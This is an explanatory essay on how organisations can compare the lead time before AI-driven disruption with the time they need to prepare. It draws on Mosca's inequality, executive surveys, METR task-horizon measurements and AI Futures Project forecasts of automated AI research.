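# How much time organisations have to prepare for AI-driven disruption

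## Lead time and preparation time

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write letters, software and legal arguments in minutes. Companies, public agencies and charities have to judge when this will change their work and whether they can adapt by then. Disruption here means a change caused by AI that stops an organisation from working as it does now. A court would be disrupted if it received more AI-written claims than its judges could hear, but a better search tool for its clerks would not count as disruption.

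Some leaders of the foremost AI laboratories expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years, while sceptics about its economic effects expect no transformation of the economy before the 2040s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND. The study uses the term AGI for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but preparation can be slow, since a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

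Neither pace alone shows whether a particular organisation is late. For that it has to subtract one length of time from another.

### The subtraction

Lead time is the time from today until a named disruption reaches the organisation. It has to be a named one, because "AI" has no arrival date, whereas "more appeals than the staff can answer" does. Preparation time runs from the decision to act until the measure works, and includes approval, buying, hiring and testing, so a signed contract does not end it. Start delay is the time from today until that decision. What remains is slack:

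slack = lead time − start delay − preparation time

If slack is negative, the organisation is late.

In an invented example, a city parking office receives 300 appeals against fines each month on 1 December 2026 and has enough staff to answer 500. It expects AI-written appeals to push the monthly total above 500 in December 2027, so its lead time is twelve months. The managers will decide what to do at their meeting on 1 March 2027, so the start delay is three months. They are considering two measures. A new case-handling system would need two months for budget approval, four for buying, three for hiring and training, and two for testing. A word limit on appeals would need one month.

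| | New case-handling system | Word limit on appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Preparation time | 11 months | 1 month |
| Measure works from | 1 February 2028 | 1 April 2027 |
| Disruption arrives | 1 December 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Slack | −2 months | +8 months |

The office is late with one measure and comfortably early with the other, so even a small office with a single problem can't give a single answer to whether it is ready for AI. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a word limit shortens the reading but doesn't reduce the number of appeals, and it hurts drivers with complicated cases.

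Deciding sooner is usually the easiest way to save time. If the managers met today, the case-handling system would have one month of slack, with no change to the technology or the budget. Each month without a decision reduces the slack by a month. Once work has begun, slack stays the same as long as the work keeps to its plan, because lead time and remaining preparation time shrink together. All these figures are estimates, so a fuller answer gives the chance of being ready in time instead of a single number of months.

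### Mosca's inequality

The comparison between lead time and preparation time comes from cryptography. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, asked whether users of encryption could replace it soon enough. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a large one would break the public-key cryptography that much of today's computer security relies on. Replacements existed, but he thought switching to them would be "neither easy nor fast".

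His test has three terms. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years that the migration to new cryptography takes, and *z* the years until someone can break the old code. If

*x* + *y* > *z*

the organisation is already late. The reason for including *x* is that an eavesdropper can copy encrypted data now, store it, and read it once the machine exists. Data that an organisation encrypts on the last day before the switch must still hold out for another *x* years.

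If an organisation's files must stay secret for ten years, migration takes five years and the code will be broken in twelve, the organisation is three years late (10 + 5 = 15 > 12). Files encrypted in the first two years will no longer be sensitive when the code is broken, and files encrypted after year five will have the new protection. Files encrypted in the three years between will become readable while they are still sensitive.

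The need for secrecy cuts an organisation's lead time from *z* to *z* − *x*, so an organisation that starts today has slack of *z* − *x* − *y*. A term like *x* also applies outside cryptography when a decision binds for years. For example, an agency that signs a seven-year contract for a call centre has to consider the state of AI in the seventh year as well as on the day of signing.

The inequality also shows how precise a forecast needs to be. Suppose *x* + *y* is fifteen years, and one expert expects the code to be broken in eight years while another expects fourteen. The organisation is late on either forecast, so the disagreement would matter only if one of them expected it to take more than fifteen years. Similarly, the parking office's start delay and preparation time for the new system add up to fourteen months, so it does not need to settle whether the flood of appeals will come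 in six months or in twelve.

### Capability date and adoption lag

Mosca's *z* depends only on when a single machine is built, because one machine in the wrong hands is enough to expose the data. Most disruptions also require wide use, so lead time depends on both a capability date and an adoption lag. The capability date is when an AI system can first do the task that matters. The adoption lag is the time from then until enough people use it to cause the disruption.

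lead time = (capability date − today) + adoption lag

Suppose that chatbots could write a competent parking appeal by 1 December 2023, and that drivers take four years to start using them for this. Adding the four years gives 1 December 2027, the date in the example. The capability date is already three years in the past, so all of the remaining lead time comes from adoption. A halt in AI research would give this office no extra time, and a better forecast of the next generation of models would not help it.

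Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Capability existence comes when a system first has the capability, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or working routines include the capability, but before broad effects on society appear. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. An organisation can face disruption well before this last stage; for example, the parking office can receive more appeals than it can handle in a year when national productivity figures show no effect.

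A forecast for one stage does not apply to the next, because different factors determine their timing. Research, computing power and money largely determine when a capability exists. Later stages depend on release decisions, law, prices, habits and the reorganisation of work. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, while economists mostly forecast the transformation. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

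Sarma and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outperform people at every task, an even chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation of labour an even chance by 2116. These dates are stale, since the first had already moved 13 years closer than in the previous year's survey and the second 48 years closer. The 69-year gap between them is poor evidence for how long adoption takes. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap among framing effects, which are differences caused by the wording of a question. The gap is good evidence that one must ask what a forecast date refers to.

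The gap between a technology's arrival and its widespread effects has no standard length either. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022. These figures measure different things, since opening an account is much less work than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, and an organisation has to decide which of the two its own disruption resembles. Drivers who paste a parking fine into a chatbot are close to the ChatGPT case, while a hospital that redesigns its wards around AI is closer to the factory. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might help with their own deployment, which would make past gaps a bad guide.

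Confusing the stages can lead organisations to act too early or too late. A manager who hears that AI will be able to do the office's work by 2028, and assumes that it will be doing that work by then, may rush into a bad contract. One who hears that the economy will not change before 2045, and relaxes about fraud, makes a worse mistake. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes something similar in six runs of a crisis exercise at RAND. Participants had to advise the American president, first on reports of a Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months, then on an American company's claim to have reached it. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the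 government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. They proposed to cut preparation time because they assumed a short lead time, and that assumption rested partly on their definition of AGI.

### Three clocks

The same capability can reach an organisation by different routes, which share a capability date but have separate adoption lags. For example, a parking office can use a model that writes fluent letters to draft its replies, drivers can use it to write their appeals, and a criminal can use it to write a convincing email to the office's cashier.

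An organisation partly controls when its own work changes, because it chooses when to buy, test and switch on the new tools. That makes waiting attractive. Sarma and colleagues accept some waiting in labour policy, where governments can respond to job losses and wage effects once these become visible. But waiting is safe only if the time from the first clear sign to the disruption is longer than the start delay and preparation time combined. Support for displaced workers could easily come too late. Sarma and colleagues say it takes years of legislative and administrative work to fund unemployment insurance, build retraining capacity and set up benefits that move with the worker. They want governments to do this before the losses appear.

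An organisation cannot control how fast its clients or rivals change. A competitor may halve its costs with AI before the organisation's next budget round. Public bodies face the same problem with their clients. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Guardian, quotes a senior caseworker for a British member of parliament as saying that AI-written letters were occasional in 2024 and that about half of the office's emails now involve AI to some degree. An office that had begun an eleven-month project when the first such letters arrived would have had a fair chance of finishing it. Hours of reading would be a better measure of this disruption than the number of items received, which can hide the strain. Transport for London's record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26 exceeded the previous peak by only 5%, but an association of local-government lawyers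 says that most complaints have grown to ten times their former length, with the longest known one running to about 200 pages.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 potential cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI-driven surges in demand on government services. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. For the twelve services whose volumes the paper charts, the link to AI rests on assertions by officials or reputable secondary sources, and only some of the surges begin around the release of ChatGPT. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan are fairly optimistic, based on precedent, that governments can stop most surges, but the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make public services harder to reach for the people who need them. Some British bodies have already set word limits or fixed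 templates for complaints, while Wiltshire Council is still considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies. Organisations that start late usually adopt whatever measures fit into the time left, which may leave their clients worse off.

An attack needs less adoption than any other kind of disruption. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm follows, and then the wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to automate spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to particular employees), gains access to an arms manufacturer's files, and sells them to a foreign state. "Wide enough" use can here mean one competent criminal, so the adoption lag may shrink to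 the time the capability takes to reach that person. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on demonstrated capabilities and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that a new capability shifts the balance between attacker and defender only if practical obstacles do not stop the attacker.

The defender also has more than one deadline along the chain. Staff names and contact details have to be out of criminals' reach before the first message goes out. Training, warnings about suspicious emails and a second person's approval for access to sensitive files have to be in place before an employee falls for a fraudulent email. Measures that limit the damage, such as the false documents that Bernardi and colleagues suggest planting among the real ones, only have to be in place before the thief profits from the files. An organisation that has missed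 the first deadline may still have positive slack for the others.

Slack shows only whether a measure will be ready on time, and a measure that is ready on time can still address the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that apply to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. Longer preparation leaves more time for changes like this.

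For each clock, an organisation has to find out which date it is assuming, what supports that date, and what it can finish before then. The assumed date, or planning horizon, comes first because every plan contains one, even if nobody chose it. An organisation that leaves AI out of a five-year budget, for example, is assuming that AI will not disrupt it for five years.

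## Which dates organisations assume, and what they have done about them

Two years is a common planning horizon in surveys of company leaders. The most recent example is *Just 11% of Companies Have Fully Integrated AI Implications into Workforce Planning* (2026) by The Conference Board, a business research organisation in New York, which surveyed 775 leaders from several countries and interviewed 35 people. Mitchell reported in *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (2026) that 39% of the leaders expected AI to reduce full-time employment slightly over the next two years and 8% expected significant reductions. Another 32% expected little or no net effect, 5% expected more staff, and 17% thought it too early to say.

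Mercer, a consulting firm, used the same period. Its survey, announced in *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026), covered nearly 12,000 executives, human resources leaders, investors and employees. Of the executives, 98% planned to redesign their organisation within two years, and 65% expected to redeploy or retrain between 11% and 30% of their workforce because of AI. According to TechRadar's *AI alone is not enough*, 99% of the executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount.

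Mercer surveyed people in September and October 2025, so its two-year horizon ends in autumn 2027, about a year before the Conference Board's, which ends around late 2028. A manager who reads Mercer's "next two years" today has roughly ten months left. The Conference Board also used a two-year window in December 2025, when 85% of workers expected AI to improve their jobs within that time (TechIntelPro, *Workers Optimistic on AI Improving Jobs*, 2025). An organisation that copies "two years" from each new survey moves its deadline back every year, so it should write down a specific date.

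### Horizons from one year to ten

Other company figures cover longer periods. More than 75% of corporate leaders expect fundamental change in work within three years, according to Seramount's *The AI-Ready HR Org* (2026), a presentation for heads of HR. A workforce planning guide by the consulting firm Deloitte sets a horizon of three to five years for long-range talent planning. Asked about 2030 in Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, 7% of chief executives expected almost no AI involvement, and 72% expected humans to remain accountable. The research and advisory firm Gartner predicts that AI will eliminate 8.9 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 10.6 million, as Tilo reported in *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (2026).

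The World Economic Forum has the longest horizon. Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), the fuller account of Mercer's survey, cites the Forum's finding that 57% of executives expect a stormy or turbulent decade. This finding covers risks of every kind, so it gives no date for AI.

People closer to AI development often assume less time. Some staff in American AI policy plan for upheaval within two to three years, partly because they believe Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects AGI by about then. Some funders outside AI have adopted similar dates. One grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat thinks AGI, or AI with comparable effects, has at least an even chance of arriving within one to six years.

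| Who assumes it | Expected change | Horizon | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders surveyed by The Conference Board | Redesigned jobs, somewhat fewer staff | 2 years, to about late 2028 | Leaders' opinion |
| Executives surveyed by Mercer | Reorganisation, some cut in headcount | 2 years, to autumn 2027 | Executives' opinion |
| Some American AI policy staff | AGI and a political crisis over AI | 2–3 years | Anthropic's expectations, conversations with people in the industry |
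| Corporate leaders cited by Seramount | "Fundamental change" in work | Within 3 years | Leaders' opinion |
| Workforce planners, in Deloitte's guide | New roles and skills | 3–5 years | The usual planning cycle |
| A grantmaker outside AI | AGI or AI with similar effects | 1–6 years, at least 50% likely | Own reading of the evidence |
| Chief executives surveyed by Cisco | AI involved in business | To 2030 | Executives' opinion |
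| Gartner, cited by Tilo | Jobs lost and created worldwide | To 2030 | Gartner's own forecast |
| World Economic Forum, cited by Marsh | A turbulent world, not specific to AI | 10 years, to about 2036 | Executives' opinion |

### Testing a horizon

A horizon can serve as a lead time only if it names a disruption, makes clear which stage the date refers to, and has a source that would change if the facts changed. Few rows of the table meet all three conditions.

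"Fundamental change" doesn't specify a disruption, so a law firm and a bus company would each have to guess what it means for them. A cut in headcount is more definite, but it can be as small as leaving one retiring clerk's post vacant. The company also decides when to make the cut, so the date doesn't indicate when clients or criminals will use AI.

The policy staff name a clear event, the arrival of AGI, but their two to three years covers only the time until the capability exists. A housing charity that uses that figure as its own lead time leaves out the adoption lag. It may also be relying on less evidence than it thinks. People who work near one another and listen to the same companies tend to repeat the same forecast, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent forecasts. The quality of the underlying forecasts is a separate matter that depends on evidence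 about the AI systems themselves.

The grantmaker's estimate is easier to use because it includes a probability. "At least 50% within six years" leaves up to a 50% chance of later arrival or none, so a funder can ask whether a ten-year programme still makes sense both with arrival inside six years and without it.

The Conference Board and Mercer appear to have put the two-year period into their company survey questions. If so, the answers show only that leaders expect a change at some point within two years, not that they think their organisations have two years to prepare. A leader who expects cuts next spring would give the same answer as one who expects them in twenty-three months.

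Deloitte's three to five years comes from the period that workforce plans cover, which does not depend on how quickly AI is improving. Companies often make these plans once a year. In a survey by Avature, a maker of HR software, only 11% of HR leaders felt very confident about predicting which skills they would need in twelve months, and confidence was lower still for two to five years, Chain Store Age reported. A long plan can still be useful for pensions or buildings, but its final year is a poor guide to when AI will matter.

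A manager can find out where a horizon comes from by asking what would make the organisation change it. If the answer is "the next budget round", the date follows the budget cycle. The invented parking office, which now receives 300 appeals a month and has staff to handle 500, could instead write in its plan that "appeals are rising by 17 a month, so they will pass 500 in December 2027". This statement identifies a disruption, concerns actual use by drivers, and rests on a count that the office can repeat. If appeals rise by 30 a month from now on, the date becomes July 2027, and the managers know that they have five months less to prepare.

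### Cisco's eighteen months

Some of the earlier deadlines organisations assumed have passed. Cisco (2023), the networking equipment company, published a survey of 8,161 business and technology leaders at private companies with at least 500 employees. Of these, 61% believed they had at most a year, or until late 2024, to put an AI strategy into effect before their business suffered significantly.

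Cisco ran its survey again in September and October 2024, with 7,985 senior leaders. This time 85% said they had less than eighteen months, or until about March or April 2026, to deploy an AI strategy before seeing negative effects. According to the press release, 59% said they had only twelve months (Cisco, 2024). About the same share had given a one-year limit in the first survey, and that year was over or nearly over by the time of the second.

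It is unclear what the eighteen months referred to. On its page about the index, Cisco describes them as the time left to deploy a strategy before the business is harmed. The press release describes them as the time left to start demonstrating AI's impact, which could just as well be a deadline set by a company's board. Half of the organisations said their chief executive and leadership were the main source of the urgency. The newsletter The AI Economy questioned the figure at the time and found no explanation for it in Cisco's report. Respondents had a much longer horizon for the benefits, since 59% thought the impact of their AI investments would surpass expectations after five years.

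Companies' readiness barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Cisco scores companies out of 100 on 49 measures, in areas such as data, staff and infrastructure, and counts those above 85 as fully prepared. These made up 14% of companies in 2023 and 13% in 2024. Cisco's *Realizing the Value of AI* (2025) again put the share at about 13%. By then, any company that had given itself twelve months in 2024 had used up nearly all of that time. A later, undated Cisco page still gives 13%, "unchanged in three years", though this may repeat the 2025 result.

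A company can deploy an AI strategy and still score below 85, and in 2023 about 95% already had a strategy or were working on one, so the 87% figure does not show how many companies missed the deadline. Readiness scores also do not measure harm, so they cannot show whether missing it had consequences. To test the deadline, someone would have to return to the companies that gave it and compare the later results of those that met it with the results of those that did not.

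The surveys show that feeling hurried did not make companies readier. In 2024, 98% of companies reported more urgency than a year earlier, yet the share that were fully prepared fell by one percentage point. The surveys also show that a deadline given without a reason is a poor forecast. The short horizons of 2026 may still be right, because AI systems can do far more now than in 2024, but they need better grounds than the earlier dates had.

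### Expected change and plans made

The Conference Board's study is the most useful for comparing expectations with plans, because the Conference Board asked the same leaders about both. Only 11% had built AI's expected effects into workforce and financial plans across the whole organisation. Another 35% had done so for some functions, roles, business units or regions, 34% were discussing the effects but had put nothing into a plan, and 13% were not yet assessing them. These four groups add up to 93%.

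Seventy per cent of leaders expected the redesign of jobs, tasks or workflows to be among their most significant AI-related workforce actions. The figure was 68% for retraining, 37% for investing in AI instead of adding staff, and 17% for cuts in the areas affected by AI (Hines, *Just 1 in 10 employers factor AI's impact into workforce plans*, 2026). Yet 47% have AI in no plan at all. Since 70% and 47% add up to 117%, at least 17% of the leaders expect to redesign work but have no plan for AI anywhere in the organisation. The overlap could be as high as 47%.

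Not all of these companies are late, since one that can retrain its staff in three months can keep talking for a while before it has to act. The survey does not show which companies still have time, because it did not compare the horizon with how long each company needs to prepare.

Unclear responsibility can lengthen the start delay further, because a good forecast may not reach anyone with the authority to act on it. A separate Conference Board study, also of 775 leaders, found that nearly two-thirds of organisations already used AI across several functions or had integrated it deeply into daily operations, but 37% of leaders said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, 2026).

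Even when executives set a priority, the department responsible for the work may not share it. In Mercer's survey, 63% of executives thought that redesigning work for AI and automation would bring the best return of any workforce measure. HR leaders' top three priorities for 2026 were instead attracting talent through a better employee experience, organising HR processes around skills, and introducing or improving HR technology. Marsh treats this as a failing of HR departments. HR leaders may also have chosen these priorities because they have to fill vacancies this year, whatever happens in two years' time.

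Confidence is also falling. The share of leaders who called their organisation well prepared for work that combines people and machines fell from 65% in 2024 to 51% in the latest Mercer survey, and only 32% of executives believed their workforce could combine human and machine abilities in the best way. Tilo (2026), in *Workforce readiness declines despite strong AI adoption, report finds*, reported a similar decline from other data. According to IT-Online, Gartner found in December 2025 that 27% of 197 executives had a comprehensive AI strategy and 20% thought their workforce was truly ready for AI.

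These percentages cannot be compared to show a trend, because "ready" means something different in each. Cisco's 13% is the share that passed a scoring system, while Mercer's 51% is based on self-assessment. Confidence can also fall without organisations doing less to prepare. A company that felt prepared when its staff had a chatbot may feel unprepared now that AI agents can carry out whole tasks, even if it has kept training them.

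Groups that expect disruption sooner have not necessarily planned better for it. Some policy staff who expect upheaval within two to three years have no specific plan for when it comes, beyond going to Washington and talking to the people they know. Funders outside AI seem to have prepared mainly for an expected surge of donations after Anthropic's stock-market listing, and much less for how AI might change the problems they fund. These are individuals' observations about their own colleagues, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of hundreds.

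### What executive surveys cannot show

Most executives have no special knowledge of when an AI system will be able to do a task, but they know more about their own budgets. Their survey answers about plans are therefore better evidence than their answers about dates, though they may overstate how developed those plans are.

Small differences in wording produce large differences in results. Mercer counted any reduction at all to reach its 99%, while the Conference Board asked about the overall effect, and 47% expected a slight or significant reduction. A company that cuts ten clerks and hires twenty engineers belongs in both Mercer's 99% and the Conference Board's 5% who expect to grow. Differences in timing and respondents may also explain some of the gap. *Most business leaders expect AI to grow workforces, not shrink them* (Tilo, 2026) reports the opposite result from a third survey.

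News coverage can add errors. Mercer's sample included 825 members of top management, including finance and technology chiefs as well as chief executives. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) described them all as chief executives and the reduction in headcount as layoffs, although a company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave.

The samples also leave out many of the organisations that need a date. Cisco's 2023 and 2024 surveys covered only companies with 500 or more employees, and a charity with twelve staff or a small town council cannot assume that it resembles those companies. Because these surveys mostly concern a company's own use of AI, they give almost no dates for disruption caused by clients, rivals or attackers using it.

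Many of the publishers also have something to sell. Cisco sells the network equipment that its index finds lacking, and its chief product officer predicted in the 2024 release that companies would eventually divide into "those that are AI companies, and those that are irrelevant". Mercer, Deloitte, Gartner and Seramount sell advice, and Avature sells HR software. Organisations that feel hurried and unprepared are likely customers for all of them. The Conference Board has less obvious reasons to raise the alarm, though its study introduces three planning tools of its own.

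Cisco's commercial interest does not make its survey numbers wrong, but Cisco did decide what to measure and which results to put in the headline. An independent company carried out the surveys, and respondents did not know who was asking, which protects the answers from some kinds of pressure. An organisation can reasonably use such surveys to see whether its peers have started planning, but to estimate when disruption will arrive it needs evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing.

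## Forecasting when the AI capabilities will exist

To date a capability, a forecaster usually needs a measure of what AI systems can do now, the speed at which that measure grows, and the level at which the capability counts as present. If the measure doubles at a steady pace,

time until the capability = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ current level)

If a capability requires an eightfold improvement in AI performance, it is three doublings away, which would take a year at four months per doubling. Forecasters disagree about how much improvement is needed and how long each doubling takes. They also disagree about whether the pace can stay steady now that AI systems do part of the research that improves them.

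### Task horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page by an American non-profit that tests AI systems, gives the best-known measure. A model's task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

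P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *h* is the task horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. An invented model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.9 would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 26 minutes.

Success "half the time" is an average over many tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An organisation interested in a particular task therefore learns more by testing the model on it than by looking up the model's horizon.

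The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or grown roughly sevenfold each year. The estimate is 196 days with data from 2019 onwards and 89 days with data from 2024 onwards.

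Suppose an organisation wants to know when an AI agent will complete a month of software work (about 167 hours) with a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, completes tasks of about 12 hours at that rate, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, or about 500 days at roughly 130 days per doubling.

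| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 12 hours | 107 days | March 2027 |
| 12 hours | 161 days | October 2027 |
| 12 hours | 89 days | January 2027 |
| 66 hours | 131 days | July 2026 |
| 5.3 hours | 131 days | November 2027 |

Uncertainty about what the model could do in February moves the forecast date by sixteen months, compared with seven months for uncertainty about the doubling time since 2023.

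### Why newer models outrun the test

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the test has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When a model completes almost every task, there are few failures to fit a curve to, so the model's horizon lies somewhere beyond the data. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

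Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In mid-January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

Independent checks support the trend more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift a forecast date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much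 easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Quick progress on short tasks was therefore weak evidence about progress on long ones.

A larger problem for most organisations is that the test uses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. METR likens the people whose times set the baseline to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the employer's history. A housing officer's work depends on that knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system can do her job.

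Time horizons depend heavily on how easily someone can check the result. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons seem to be around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and half to a third as long on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies as on METR's. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, is easiest to use where a computer can do the scoring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

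METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports how public models performed on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the results as continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker performance on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI will probably become capable of work that consists mostly of judgement later than the software trend suggests, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much later.

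### From faster programmers to the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when AI will take over AI development. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group first used METR's time horizon to date this milestone, but nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. In April 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years of human work to one, at 80% reliability, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). With his assumed doubling time of four months, this change alone made his forecast about six months earlier.

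In August 2026 the group turned to a measure with a clearer finishing line: how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the simple version of the model tracks the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 at the Automated Coder. The quantity that has to grow therefore goes from 1 to 19:

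5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives spring 2028.

The evidence for the inputs is weak. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 in April, but people tend to overestimate their own speed-ups. The staff figure rose from 1.25 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened that to three and a half months because an unusually strong model had inflated the last figure. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. Changing one input at a time shows how much the forecast depends on these choices.

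| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up required | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast date depends least on the threshold for counting the capability as reached. Raising that threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by four months, while competing estimates of how much AI helps programmers today produce dates that span twenty months.

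AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts a good deal. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 the group had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August it moved them only slightly earlier.

As a separate check, the forecasters compared events with *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In August they estimated that actual progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But the estimate combines several measures, and the one that matters most for this milestone, the speed-up of AI research, was much further behind schedule than the others.

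All the August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no law, treaty or voluntary pause to slow it. An organisation that expects such a slowdown should choose later dates.

### When AI speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, cast doubt on the August forecasts. It examined how much AI was accelerating research and development (R&D) at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

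Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main published measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, shows a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, because with one, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of existing before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to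 automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The forecasters tried several methods. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027, extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and their full model, fitted to METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The full model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the forecasters now think has happened, which is a good reason to move the dates but also a reason to trust the model less.

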